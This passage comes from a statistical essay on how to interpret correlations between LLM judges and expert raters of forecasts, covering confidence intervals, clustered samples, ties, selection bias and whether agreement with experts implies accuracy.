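By the parity argument, the detail judge is better than an expert and the reasoning judge is very slightly worse. Correcting for unreliability still favors the detail judge, raising it to 0.83 and the reasoning judge to 0.55, because the shared view it estimates includes the experts' bias toward detail. The fair benchmark and the alternative annotator test have the same problem because both use the experts' scores as the standard.

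The proportions are deliberately unfavourable, but a preference for detail is realistic. The ACE raters tended to prefer long rationales, and Liu and colleagues found something similar in LLM judges. They had a model expand short summaries of research ideas into full plans without changing the core idea. For one of their systems, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for the idea's potential contribution changed by at most 0.14. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a fuller plan can fill gaps in an argument, but Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is.

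The experts in their study did not score both a short and a long version of the same idea, so the study can't show whether people have the same tendency. Soundness was the only dimension on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, as we would expect if detail raised Astra's scores more than theirs. But scores for overall quality also rose with detail, and on those Astra agreed with the experts as much as they agreed with each other. Having experts as well as judges score both versions would test this directly and fairly cheaply.

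A judge and an expert can also share errors because one influenced the other, as may have happened in IdeaForecastBench, where an expert read the judge's reasons before reconsidering. Experts who ask a chatbot for help with their ratings would create the same problem. In extreme cases, the correction for unreliability gives an impossible correlation, above 1. If a judge correlated at 0.60 with one expert and the experts correlated at only 0.33 with each other, the corrected figure would be 1.04. Chance in a small sample or an underestimate of the experts' reliability can also produce such a figure, but it is a good reason to check whether the ratings were independent.

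Mistakes that only the judge makes are much easier to find than mistakes it shares with the experts, because they lower agreement. In TASTE, the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the models' justifications. When they removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If the researchers had shared the models' tendency to reward direct answers, agreement would have been higher and nobody would have had a reason to look for the problem. They also found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

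## How certain is a reported correlation, and what can distort it?

A reported correlation comes from a sample of forecasts, and another sample would have given a different number. The benchmarks and corrections for unreliability don't account for this. CUSP's ρ of 0.33 comes from only 60 answers, so the judge might be barely better than guessing or fairly good.

### An interval for a correlation

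A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true correlation, which is the one researchers would find with an unlimited supply of similar forecasts. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation.

The usual recipe, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for correlations near 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, an estimate can fall a long way below it but not a long way above. In 1915 the statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale:

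z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

On the stretched scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of forecasts. For CUSP, z is 0.343 and the standard error is 1/√57, or 0.132, so the interval for z runs from 0.08 to 0.60. The formula ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts this to an interval for ρ of 0.08 to 0.54. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge orders between 53% and 69% of pairs the same way a person would.

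The same calculation shows how many forecasts a study needs. For a reported ρ of 0.45:

| Independent forecasts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.22 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| 260 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

It takes about 260 forecasts to pin the correlation down to within 0.1, more than four times CUSP's sample.

Fisher worked this out for Pearson's r, and ρ needs a slightly larger standard error. De Winter and colleagues mention two common adjustments, and the one by Bonett and Wright leaves CUSP's interval unchanged to two decimal places. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, warn that such approximations can be inaccurate. They instead estimate the standard error from the data, using a method that also handles ties, and provide software for it. Kendall's τ needs its own standard error, which is two-thirds as large as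 ρ's when the two sets of scores are unrelated and have no ties.

Some error bars in validation studies measure only how much results vary when the judge scores the same items again. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, compared a panel of LLM judges with expert ratings of the novelty of 98 research proposals. Over three runs, ρ averaged 0.391 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The panel was therefore consistent across runs, but its agreement with experts could differ more on other proposals. Fisher's method, which accounts for the limited number of proposals, gives an interval of 0.21 to 0.55.

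The human benchmark is uncertain too. Yu and colleagues estimated the experts' own agreement at 0.415, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.61. With the three runs averaged, the judges fell short of this by 0.008, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to +0.25. The judges could be much worse than the experts or noticeably better, so Yu and colleagues rightly don't claim that the two are equivalent.

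### Several forecasts on one question

The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, but they aren't if five models each answer the same 40 questions. Suppose one question is about a new tram line, and the judge has no information that the certifying office keeps sending back the paperwork for such lines. It will probably overrate all five forecasts on that question. Five forecasts on one question therefore provide less information about the judge than five forecasts on different questions.

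The design effect estimates how much less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of forecasts per question and ICC, the intraclass correlation, here measures how alike forecasts on the same question are. With m = 5 and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 200 forecasts are worth about 91 independent ones. The interval around 0.45 widens from 0.33–0.55 to 0.27–0.60. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages rather than correlations.

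*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for clustering made standard errors on real benchmarks up to three times as large. A threefold increase is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample.

A more direct method is to resample whole questions, known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 40 questions at random from the 40 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
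2. Keep all five forecasts on each question drawn, and repeat them if the question appears more than once.
3. Calculate the correlation.
4. Do this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual forecasts would treat related scores as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out for a similar case. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples the 24 tables from which its 154 test items were built, rather than the items themselves.

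Resampling can't make up for a shortage of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that the usual adjustment for clustering doesn't fix this. PreScience has 100 candidate abstracts but only ten papers, so its agreement figure is less certain than it would be with 100 independent abstracts. If experts have time to judge 200 forecasts, 100 questions with two forecasts each will usually be better than 20 questions with ten each.

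### What a small p-value shows

Wu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.34 for CUSP, with p < 0.01. This p-value means that if the judge's scores were unrelated to the human scores, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur in fewer than 1% of samples. The result is good evidence that the judge does better than chance, but very little evidence of how much better.

With enough forecasts, even a negligible correlation has a small p-value. In a sample of 2,267, the number of applications in the British grant study, a ρ of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.02, although a judge with that correlation would order only about 52% of pairs as the reviewers did. With only 20 forecasts, by contrast, a judge whose true correlation is 0.45 would fail to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05 about half the time.

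A small p-value doesn't show strong agreement, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. With 100 outputs, even a ρ of 0.35 has a p-value below 0.001. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on 100 outputs and concludes from p-values far below 0.001 that their scores are "highly consistent". The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is the size of ρ, which was 0.86 for factuality and 0.75 for fluency.

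### Restricted range

A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for systematic differences between the sample and the forecasts that the judge will score later.

One common difference is in how much the forecasts vary in quality. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is 0.6 times the expert's plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation is then 0.6. Now take a set of forecasts whose expert scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The part of the judge's score that follows the experts shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.3, while the error stays at 0.8, so the correlation falls to

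0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.35

The judge is as good as before, but the forecasts are harder to tell apart. If the experts' scores are as noisy as the judge's, the correlation falls further, and halving the spread of true quality reduces it from 0.6 to 0.27.

A few very bad systems can inflate a correlation because almost any measure ranks them last. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that the scores of leading automatic measures of machine translation correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all the systems in an annual competition, but the correlation dropped markedly among the few best systems.

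A sample can also be too varied. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people rate 300 texts, with equal shares that the judge had scored low, middling and high. This is a sensible way to test a judge across its whole scale, but it raises the correlation, and the paper warns readers not to generalise from that figure.

The right range of forecast quality in a validation sample depends on what the judge is for. The sample should include hopeless forecasts if the judge will screen them out, but only the best models' forecasts if the judge will choose among those. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) adds that the questions can also restrict the range, since forecasts are similar in quality when every model answers a question well or every model answers it badly.

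### Mixing easy and hard questions

A correlation over all forecasts depends both on how well a judge can tell which questions attracted better forecasts and on how well it can tell which forecast on a given question is better. In this invented example, two judges score four forecasts on an easy question and four on a hard one.

| Forecast | Question | Expert | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
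| A | Easy | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| B | Easy | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| C | Easy | 18 | 23 | 21 |
| D | Easy | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| E | Hard | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| F | Hard | 11 | 12 | 22 |
| G | Hard | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| H | Hard | 9 | 13 | 20 |

The first judge's ranking of the forecasts within each question is unrelated to the expert's (ρ = 0). Its pooled ρ, over all eight forecasts, is still 0.76 because it scores every forecast on the easy question above every forecast on the hard one. The second judge ranks the forecasts on each question exactly as the expert does (ρ = 1), but its pooled ρ is only 0.49 because it uses the same range of scores for both questions. If it had scored every forecast on the hard question above every forecast on the easy one, its pooled ρ would have been −0.52.

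Someone picking the best of several forecasts on a question would want the second judge, but would choose the first if they relied on the pooled correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this mistake in systems that generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one the judge prefers. To avoid it, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates agreement within each query and then averages over queries. The pooled figure is more relevant when the judge compares forecasts on different questions, such as when deciding which ones an editor should check.

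CUSP's 0.33 is a pooled figure. The check covered 60 questions with one scored answer each, so nobody can calculate a correlation within questions.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on translation, uses "sentinel" metrics to test methods for measuring agreement. One of these metrics is given only the source text, so it scores every translation of a passage the same, and any agreement it achieves must come from differences between passages. Forecasting researchers could run a similar test by asking a judge to score forecasts after reading only the questions. If its pooled correlation with experts came close to that of a judge that also read the forecasts, the second judge might be assessing little more than the question.

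### Ties and scores near the top

LLM judges often give most forecasts similar, high scores. If a judge gives 70% of forecasts a 4, 20% a 5 and 10% a 3, it ties 54% of all pairs, and only the other 46% provide evidence of how well it ranks forecasts.

Correcting for ties doesn't fully solve this. Suppose experts rate 50 of 100 forecasts as good, and the judge rates those 50 and 40 others as good. The judge never puts a pair in the opposite order from the experts, but τ-b is only 0.33. Pohle and colleagues prefer Goodman and Kruskal's γ, which leaves out every pair that either rater ties. Here γ is 1, which is accurate for the pairs it counts but doesn't reflect the 40 forecasts that the judge accepted and the experts rejected. A study with many ties should therefore report how many there are, whichever coefficient it uses.

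In the extreme case, the judge gives everything the same label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how LLMs set up risk predictions, reports that its judge agreed with the authors on whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 cases. The judge had labeled all 105 faithful, including the three that weren't, so κ is 0.

### Authors as annotators

In that study, as in PreScience, the authors supplied the human labels. Authors know the task well, but they often wrote the rubric and may have adjusted the judge's prompt until its verdicts looked right to them. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies the rubric as they intended, but not that outside experts would read the rubric the same way.

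In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, an author labelled 504 answers using written rules, without seeing the judge's verdicts or which version of a model had produced each answer. Hiding this information prevents the author from favouring a particular result, but the author's idea of a correct answer may still be unusual. For this reason, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), who had two of their authors mark models' exam answers in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, call the result an initial validation.

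### Choosing the judge on the sample that is reported

Researchers often try several judges or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the experts. Its correlation on that sample is then likely to be too high, because it probably came out on top partly by chance.

Suppose researchers test ten prompts on the same 60 forecasts, and each prompt has a true correlation of 0.40. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.55. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so about 0.5 might be more realistic. The researchers would then report 0.5 for a judge whose correlation on new forecasts would be about 0.40. An ordinary confidence interval or p-value doesn't correct for choosing the best of ten prompts.

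Yu and colleagues used the 98 proposals to help choose how their novelty judge searches for and ranks earlier papers, so they call its correlation a "development-set assessment" rather than an independent test. *Damage Predicts Recovery* used the author's labels both to choose between two judges and to measure the winner's reported 91.4% agreement. With only two candidates, at 91.4% and 90.0%, the bias from this selection is probably small. The paper also repeated its analysis with the other judge, and all its significant comparisons kept the same direction.

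The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of questions and measure agreement on another, keeping all forecasts on a question in the same set. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) splits its data this way. It uses 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and sets aside 10% of the articles, with all their summaries, for tuning.

### What a validation report has to state

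A reader can interpret a correlation between a judge and experts only if the report gives:

- **The sample:** how many forecasts, questions and forecasting models it covers, how the researchers drew them, and how widely the scores vary compared with the full set.
- **The raters:** who they were, whether they helped to design the study, what they could see, how many scored each forecast, and how well they agreed.
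- **The comparison:** which coefficient and tie correction the researchers used, whether they pooled questions, and whether they compared the judge with single experts or with a combined score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) calculates agreement both ways.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval that allows for several forecasts on one question.
- **The selection:** how many judges and prompts the researchers tried, and whether they chose among them on the same forecasts.

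The sampling method can change measured agreement substantially. *Damage Predicts Recovery* sampled 504 of 3,000 answers, taking all 252 on which two judges had disagreed and 252 on which they had agreed. Disagreements therefore made up half the sample but only about 8% of the original answers. Weighting the two groups by their original shares gave 91.4% agreement, whereas the unweighted figure would have been about 77%.

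*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.275 for one small model (interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for another (0.178 to 0.491). The intervals overlap so much that the correlations give little reason to prefer the second model. The study also reports each model's average bias, which differs much more clearly. The first model scored 23 points too high on average, and the second 9.5.

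The simplest way to meet most of these requirements is to publish the individual scores, each labelled with its question, forecasting model and rater. Readers can then calculate whichever correlation suits their purpose.

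## Does agreement with experts show that a forecast is likely to be accurate?

Suppose a careful validation study finds that a judge's scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.45, and other research has found that forecasts the experts rate highly tend to be more accurate. These two findings don't imply that forecasts the judge rates highly also tend to be more accurate.

### What two correlations imply about a third

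Write a for the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores, and b for the correlation between the experts' scores and accuracy. The correlation between the judge's scores and accuracy can then be anything between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To see why, we can put all the scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is then a times the experts' score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the experts' score. Accuracy is b times the experts' score plus a different remainder, also uncorrelated with the experts' score. The term ab is the part of the correlation between the judge's score and accuracy that runs through the experts' score. The rest depends on how the two remainders correlate, which a and b don't constrain. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves the bounds and shows that both can be reached.

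| Judge and experts (a) | Experts and accuracy (b) | ab | Possible range for judge and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.72 to 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.83 |

Even a judge whose ratings correlate with experts' at 0.90 could in principle prefer the less accurate forecasts. Langford, Schwertman and Owens proved in 2001 that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third one if their squares add up to more than 1, a rule cited in Wiseman and Sørensen's *Bounds with Imperfect Instruments* (2017). If the judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.45, the experts' ratings would have to correlate with accuracy at above 0.89 to guarantee that the judge's do so positively. That is far higher than anyone has found for ratings of forecasts.

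The extremes are unlikely in practice. If nothing else is known, the best guess is ab, which is about 0.14 in the first row. That guess is exactly right when the judge's departures from the experts are unrelated to accuracy. The true value will be higher if the judge detects errors the experts miss, and lower if it gives high scores to fluent nonsense. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the value is above or below ab.

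### Sixty markers of good and bad reasoning

The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* measured all three correlations on real forecasts. The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" means using past cases or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. Before scoring the full sample, the researchers recorded whether they expected each pattern to go with better or worse accuracy. GPT-4o then scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 for every pattern, depending on how clearly it appeared.

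The main sample was 55,463 forecasts from the ACE tournament, each with a rationale of at least ten words. The researchers dropped ten patterns because they were so rare, and combined the other fifty into one score with LASSO, a form of regression that gives zero weight to predictors that add little. Nineteen patterns kept some weight. The largest positive weight was for rationales that fit the stated probability, and the largest negative weight was for extreme confidence.

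The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from that of the median of up to eleven preceding forecasts on the same question. A positive result means the forecaster beat the crowd, and the comparison avoids penalizing forecasters for choosing hard questions. The combined marker score's correlation with this measure was 0.19 for individual forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters judged on at least ten questions in a season. Older methods of text analysis, such as counting words from psychological dictionaries, reached 0.06 and 0.39 respectively.

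Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. For this subset, the researchers took the marker weights from earlier seasons only.

| Correlation between | Single forecasts (5,190) | Whole forecasters (141) |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and accuracy | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Markers and accuracy | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human ratings and markers | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The markers did much better than the human ratings on individual forecasts, but their advantage was smaller and not statistically significant for forecasters overall (p = 0.097).

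The human ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and with the markers at 0.17. If the markers were related to accuracy only through what the human ratings captured, they would have correlated with accuracy at about 0.01 (0.07 × 0.17). The actual correlation was 0.23, so almost everything the markers captured about accuracy was missing from the human ratings. A researcher who kept only LLM scores that agreed well with the raters would have discarded the marker score.

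This doesn't show that GPT-4o reads rationales better than people, because the comparison favoured the markers. The researchers had fitted the marker weights to accuracy, but the human raters had been asked about usefulness. GPT-4o also saw the forecasters' probabilities, which the raters didn't, and it needed them for the marker with the largest positive weight.

An ordinary LLM judge applies a rubric whose weights nobody has fitted to outcomes, so in that important respect it is closer to the human raters than to the markers.

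### The weight that raters gave to length

The raters mostly favored rationales with features associated with better accuracy, such as specific facts and attention to timing. They gave lower ratings to rationales that showed gut feeling or confirmation bias, which were associated with worse accuracy. Across all the features, a feature's correlation with ratings and its correlation with accuracy were correlated at 0.45.

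But the raters gave some features far too much weight, especially length. The square root of a rationale's word count, which gives extra words less weight in longer rationales, had a correlation of 0.62 with the average rating. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.03 in the rated subset and within 0.01 of zero in the main sample.

The researchers also used the fifty patterns and length to predict human ratings in one regression and accuracy in another. Length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative weight for accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight for accuracy, which was negative, and almost no weight for ratings. The two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06. The true mismatch is probably smaller, because regression weights are unstable when predictors overlap as much as these do, but the result for length doesn't depend on the regressions.

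A program that only counted words would therefore have agreed with these raters better than many LLM judges agree with experts. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, it would have ordered about 71% of pairs the same way as the average rating, while providing no information about which forecast was more accurate. This makes the hypothetical judge in the discussion of shared mistakes, which measured only detail, more plausible. Anyone validating a judge can easily check for this problem by reporting how well length alone agrees with the experts.

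The length of a rationale is sometimes informative. Over a whole season, forecasters who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because people who take more care with their writing also take more care with their forecasts.

### A replication with a different result

The researchers repeated the comparison, keeping the marker weights from ACE, on 42,809 rationales from the later experiment. Raters in that experiment judged how helpful each rationale was for updating a forecast, and forecasters estimated quantities by giving a median and a range. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have included answers to the ACE questions, which date from 2011 to 2015, but not to the later experiment's questions, which resolved in summer 2025.

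This time, human ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly better than the markers at 0.16. For whole forecasters, the markers still did better, at 0.46 against 0.33. The very weak link between human ratings and accuracy in ACE therefore does not hold in every setting. The new raters answered a question closer to accuracy, which may explain the improvement, but the forecasters, topics and format had also changed. Length was the best single predictor of the new ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. In ACE, it was a close second to the use of specific facts.

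It is still unclear whether people or markers are better at assessing single forecasts. The researchers report that the difference between 0.19 and 0.16 is statistically significant, but the 42,809 rationales cover only 24 questions. One surprising outcome changes the accuracy of more than a thousand forecasts, so a different set of 24 questions could easily reverse a gap this small. The rated ACE rationales cover more questions, but 87 is still far fewer than 5,190.

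Human ratings and markers may predict accuracy best when combined. In the replication, they correlated at only 0.26, so each captured information the other missed. The best weighted combination would have correlated with accuracy at about 0.22. In ACE, however, adding the human ratings to the markers would have made almost no difference.

### Weak forecasts are easier to recognise than excellent ones

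The researchers sorted the 55,463 ACE forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest. It then rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Human ratings of the ACE subset showed a similar but weaker pattern, with some difference among the lowest three groups and no detectable difference within the middle or top three. But in the replication, human ratings distinguished better forecasts from worse ones across the whole range.

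A likely reason is that a rationale can contain a visible mistake, such as overlooking the deadline, but much of what makes a forecast excellent isn't written down. Two people can write equally sensible paragraphs about whether a tram line will open on time, yet one may put the chance at 60% and the other at 85%.

The researchers also tested whether the markers could improve a crowd forecast. From the first thirty forecasts on a question, they kept the ten or twenty with the best marker scores. This barely improved the accuracy of the median, which already limits the influence of outlying forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy, or by their average marker score over the season, worked better.

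Studies of AI forecasters also find a loose link between reasoning and accuracy. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that had already resolved, hiding all evidence dated after a simulated forecast date. In some settings, the models also drew a diagram of the events they expected to drive the outcome, and the researchers measured what share of the five most important events, as identified in hindsight, appeared in it.

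| Setting | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram, no search | Key events included | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no diagram | Cited sources that proved relevant | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Key events included | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and diagram | Cited sources that proved relevant | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Correct and incorrect forecasts differed substantially only when the model used both search and a diagram, and then mainly on sources. Adding the diagram to search also lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%, so having the model set out its reasoning more fully did not improve its forecasts. The measure itself accounts for some of the weak separation between correct and incorrect forecasts. It counts an event as included only if its wording and date are close to the reference, and human reviewers accepted just 68% of the reference events they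 checked. But Chi and colleagues used hindsight to decide which events mattered, and a judge without it would probably find it even harder to tell correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

The link looks stronger for averages over many forecasts, though the evidence is limited. Yang and colleagues report reasoning scores and Brier scores for five prominent models in Prophet Arena. GPT-5 was best and Llama 4 Scout worst on both, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on reasoning and fourth on the Brier score. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is 0.70. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

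### When a model forecasts better than the experts

Judging a model by its agreement with experts can also make a good model look mediocre. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a prediction tournament on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still open, so neither people nor models could have known the results.

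Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Each LLM made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. The number of wins determined the ranking. A group of 346 managers made three such comparisons each, and the researchers combined the results into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

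| Forecaster | ρ with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%.

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58, so using the investors to validate the models would have shown low to moderate agreement. The best investor's ranking correlated with the results at 0.45. From these figures, the product rule would have predicted a correlation with the results of at most 0.58 × 0.45, or 0.26, for a top model, but the best model reached 0.74. Csaszar and colleagues note that, without outcomes, high agreement could reflect shared biases. They make this point about an earlier study in which LLM evaluations of startup pitches correlated with those of venture capitalists at 0.52.

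The size of the gap between the best model and the best investor is uncertain. With 30 projects, a 95% interval for the best investor's ρ runs from about 0.11 to 0.70, and the gap has a p-value of 0.063. Three students or recent graduates are a small sample of investors, and sorting 30 projects at once may be harder than comparing them two at a time. The best models did well again on a second set of 26 projects, with ρ at about 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.69 for a version of GPT-5, but no people were tested on that set.

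The models in this tournament also made their own forecasts, whereas an LLM judge scores forecasts made by others. The results show that a model can be much better at forecasting than its agreement with experts suggests, but not that Gemini would be good at judging from rationales which forecasts are accurate.

### How much noisy outcomes explain

A defender of expert ratings can rightly reply that a single outcome is a poor test of a forecast. In an invented example, every event has a 70% chance of happening, half of the forecasts say 70%, and the other half say 50%. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.21, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Even if a judge correctly identified every 70% forecast as the better kind, its ratings would correlate with accuracy at only 0.15. If each forecaster answered 50 such questions and always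 gave the same kind of forecast, the judge's ratings would correlate with the forecasters' average accuracy at 0.74.

Real track records show the same contrast. In ACE, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts in the next season. By comparison, the correlation of 0.19 for the human ratings in the replication is good.

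Noise in outcomes can't explain why the human ratings did so much worse than the markers in ACE, because the researchers compared both with the same outcomes. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain it either, because each rationale had about eleven ratings, which made the averages fairly reliable. Correcting for the remaining noise raises the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.08.

A better defence is that the raters were judging usefulness, not trying to predict accuracy, and a rationale can be useful even if the forecast it accompanies is inaccurate. For example, a rationale that points out an overlooked court ruling helps readers even if its writer gives the ruling too much weight. The 0.07 is therefore evidence against treating the ratings as a measure of accuracy, but not evidence that the raters did their own task badly.

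Outcomes can also mislead, because a forecaster can be right without foresight. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the WorldReasoner questions correctly without any search tools. When Chi and colleagues left out questions that opened before the model's training data ended, its accuracy fell to 52.7%. Much of its apparent skill was probably memory, which could not be detected from the overall accuracy figure alone.

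### Choosing between experts and outcomes

Agreement with experts is the right target when the user wants to know what experts think. An organisation may want briefings that its analysts find clear and useful, or instructors may want to know whether their students consider base rates. Expert opinion may also be the best available standard for conditional forecasts whose outcomes nobody will observe. In these cases, a correlation of 0.45 with suitable experts is direct evidence of how well the LLM judge performs.

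Claims about accuracy should be tested against outcomes, whether the claim is that a new model forecasts better than an old one or that the forecasts a judge rejects are more often wrong. This takes many resolved questions. If a judge's scores correlate with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.16, researchers need about 300 forecasts on separate questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a correlation of 0.07, they need about 1,600. The samples of 60 to 170 forecasts that experts scored for CUSP and Prophet Arena would be too small, even if every question had resolved.

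Some rubrics need to be checked against both expert judgment and published research. In CUSP, feasible plans were seldom the right ones, so experts should check the feasibility scores, and the alignment scores should be checked against the published research.

The best measure of accuracy also depends on the decision. In the Kickstarter tournament, the managers' combined ranking had a ρ of only 0.19, and the best investor's had a ρ of 0.45. But the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the investor's top five. Most of the money went to a few projects, and the managers put more of those near the top. Their ranking was therefore more useful for choosing five projects to fund, even though the investor's was better for ordering all 30.

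Forecasts about the distant future are the hardest case because their outcomes won't be known for years. Researchers can test the judge on similar questions that resolve sooner and assume that the result carries over. The markers give this assumption some support, since they kept most of their predictive power when the researchers applied them more than a decade later to estimates of quantities instead of geopolitical yes-or-no questions. But the ACE questions were open for only weeks or months, so success on them is little evidence that a judge can recognise a good forecast for 2040.

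## Can a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 support decisions about individual forecasts?

Whether a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 is enough depends on how the judge's scores are used. An editor who reads forecasts in the order the judge ranks them loses little when the judge is wrong, but a company that acts on the judge's top choice without reading it may lose a lot. The calculations below assume a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.45 between the judge's scores and an expert's. They also assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, which gives a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.467.

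### Choosing the better of two

On a random pair of forecasts, this judge sides with the expert about 65% of the time. But the user can also see how far apart the judge's two scores are. If they differ by g standard deviations, the chance that the expert prefers the same forecast is

Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

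| Gap between the judge's scores (standard deviations) | Expert prefers the same forecast | Pairs with a gap at least this wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 86% |
| 1 | 65% | 48% |
| 2 | 77% | 16% |
| 3 | 87% | 3% |

A user could accept the judge's choice when the gap is at least two standard deviations and send the other pairs to an expert. The judge would then match the expert on about 83% of the pairs it decided, but it would decide only one pair in six.

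### Picking the best of many

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 forecasts and the user keeps its top 100. For a forecast that the judge puts x standard deviations above average, the chance of being in the expert's top tenth is

Φ((rx − 1.28) / √(1 − r²))

because the top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The chance is 22% for a forecast that only just makes the judge's top tenth and 46% for one at 2.58 standard deviations. Averaged over the judge's top 100, it is about 30%, compared with 10% for forecasts picked at random. So about 70 of the 100 are not among the expert's best, and about 18 are in the expert's bottom half.

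A second expert might do no better than an LLM judge. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.33, as in the ACE tournament, only about 23% of the forecasts in one expert's top tenth will also be in the other's. That is a good reason to have several experts make the final selection.

Picking the single best forecast is harder still. If scores follow a bell curve, the expert's favourite of 100 forecasts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the expert's scale. The judge's favourite is equally far above the mean on the judge's scale, but with a correlation of 0.467 it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations (0.467 × 2.5) above the mean on the expert's, roughly level with the expert's 12th-best forecast. The judge and the expert pick the same forecast about 9% of the time, and about 10% of the time the expert rates the judge's pick below average.

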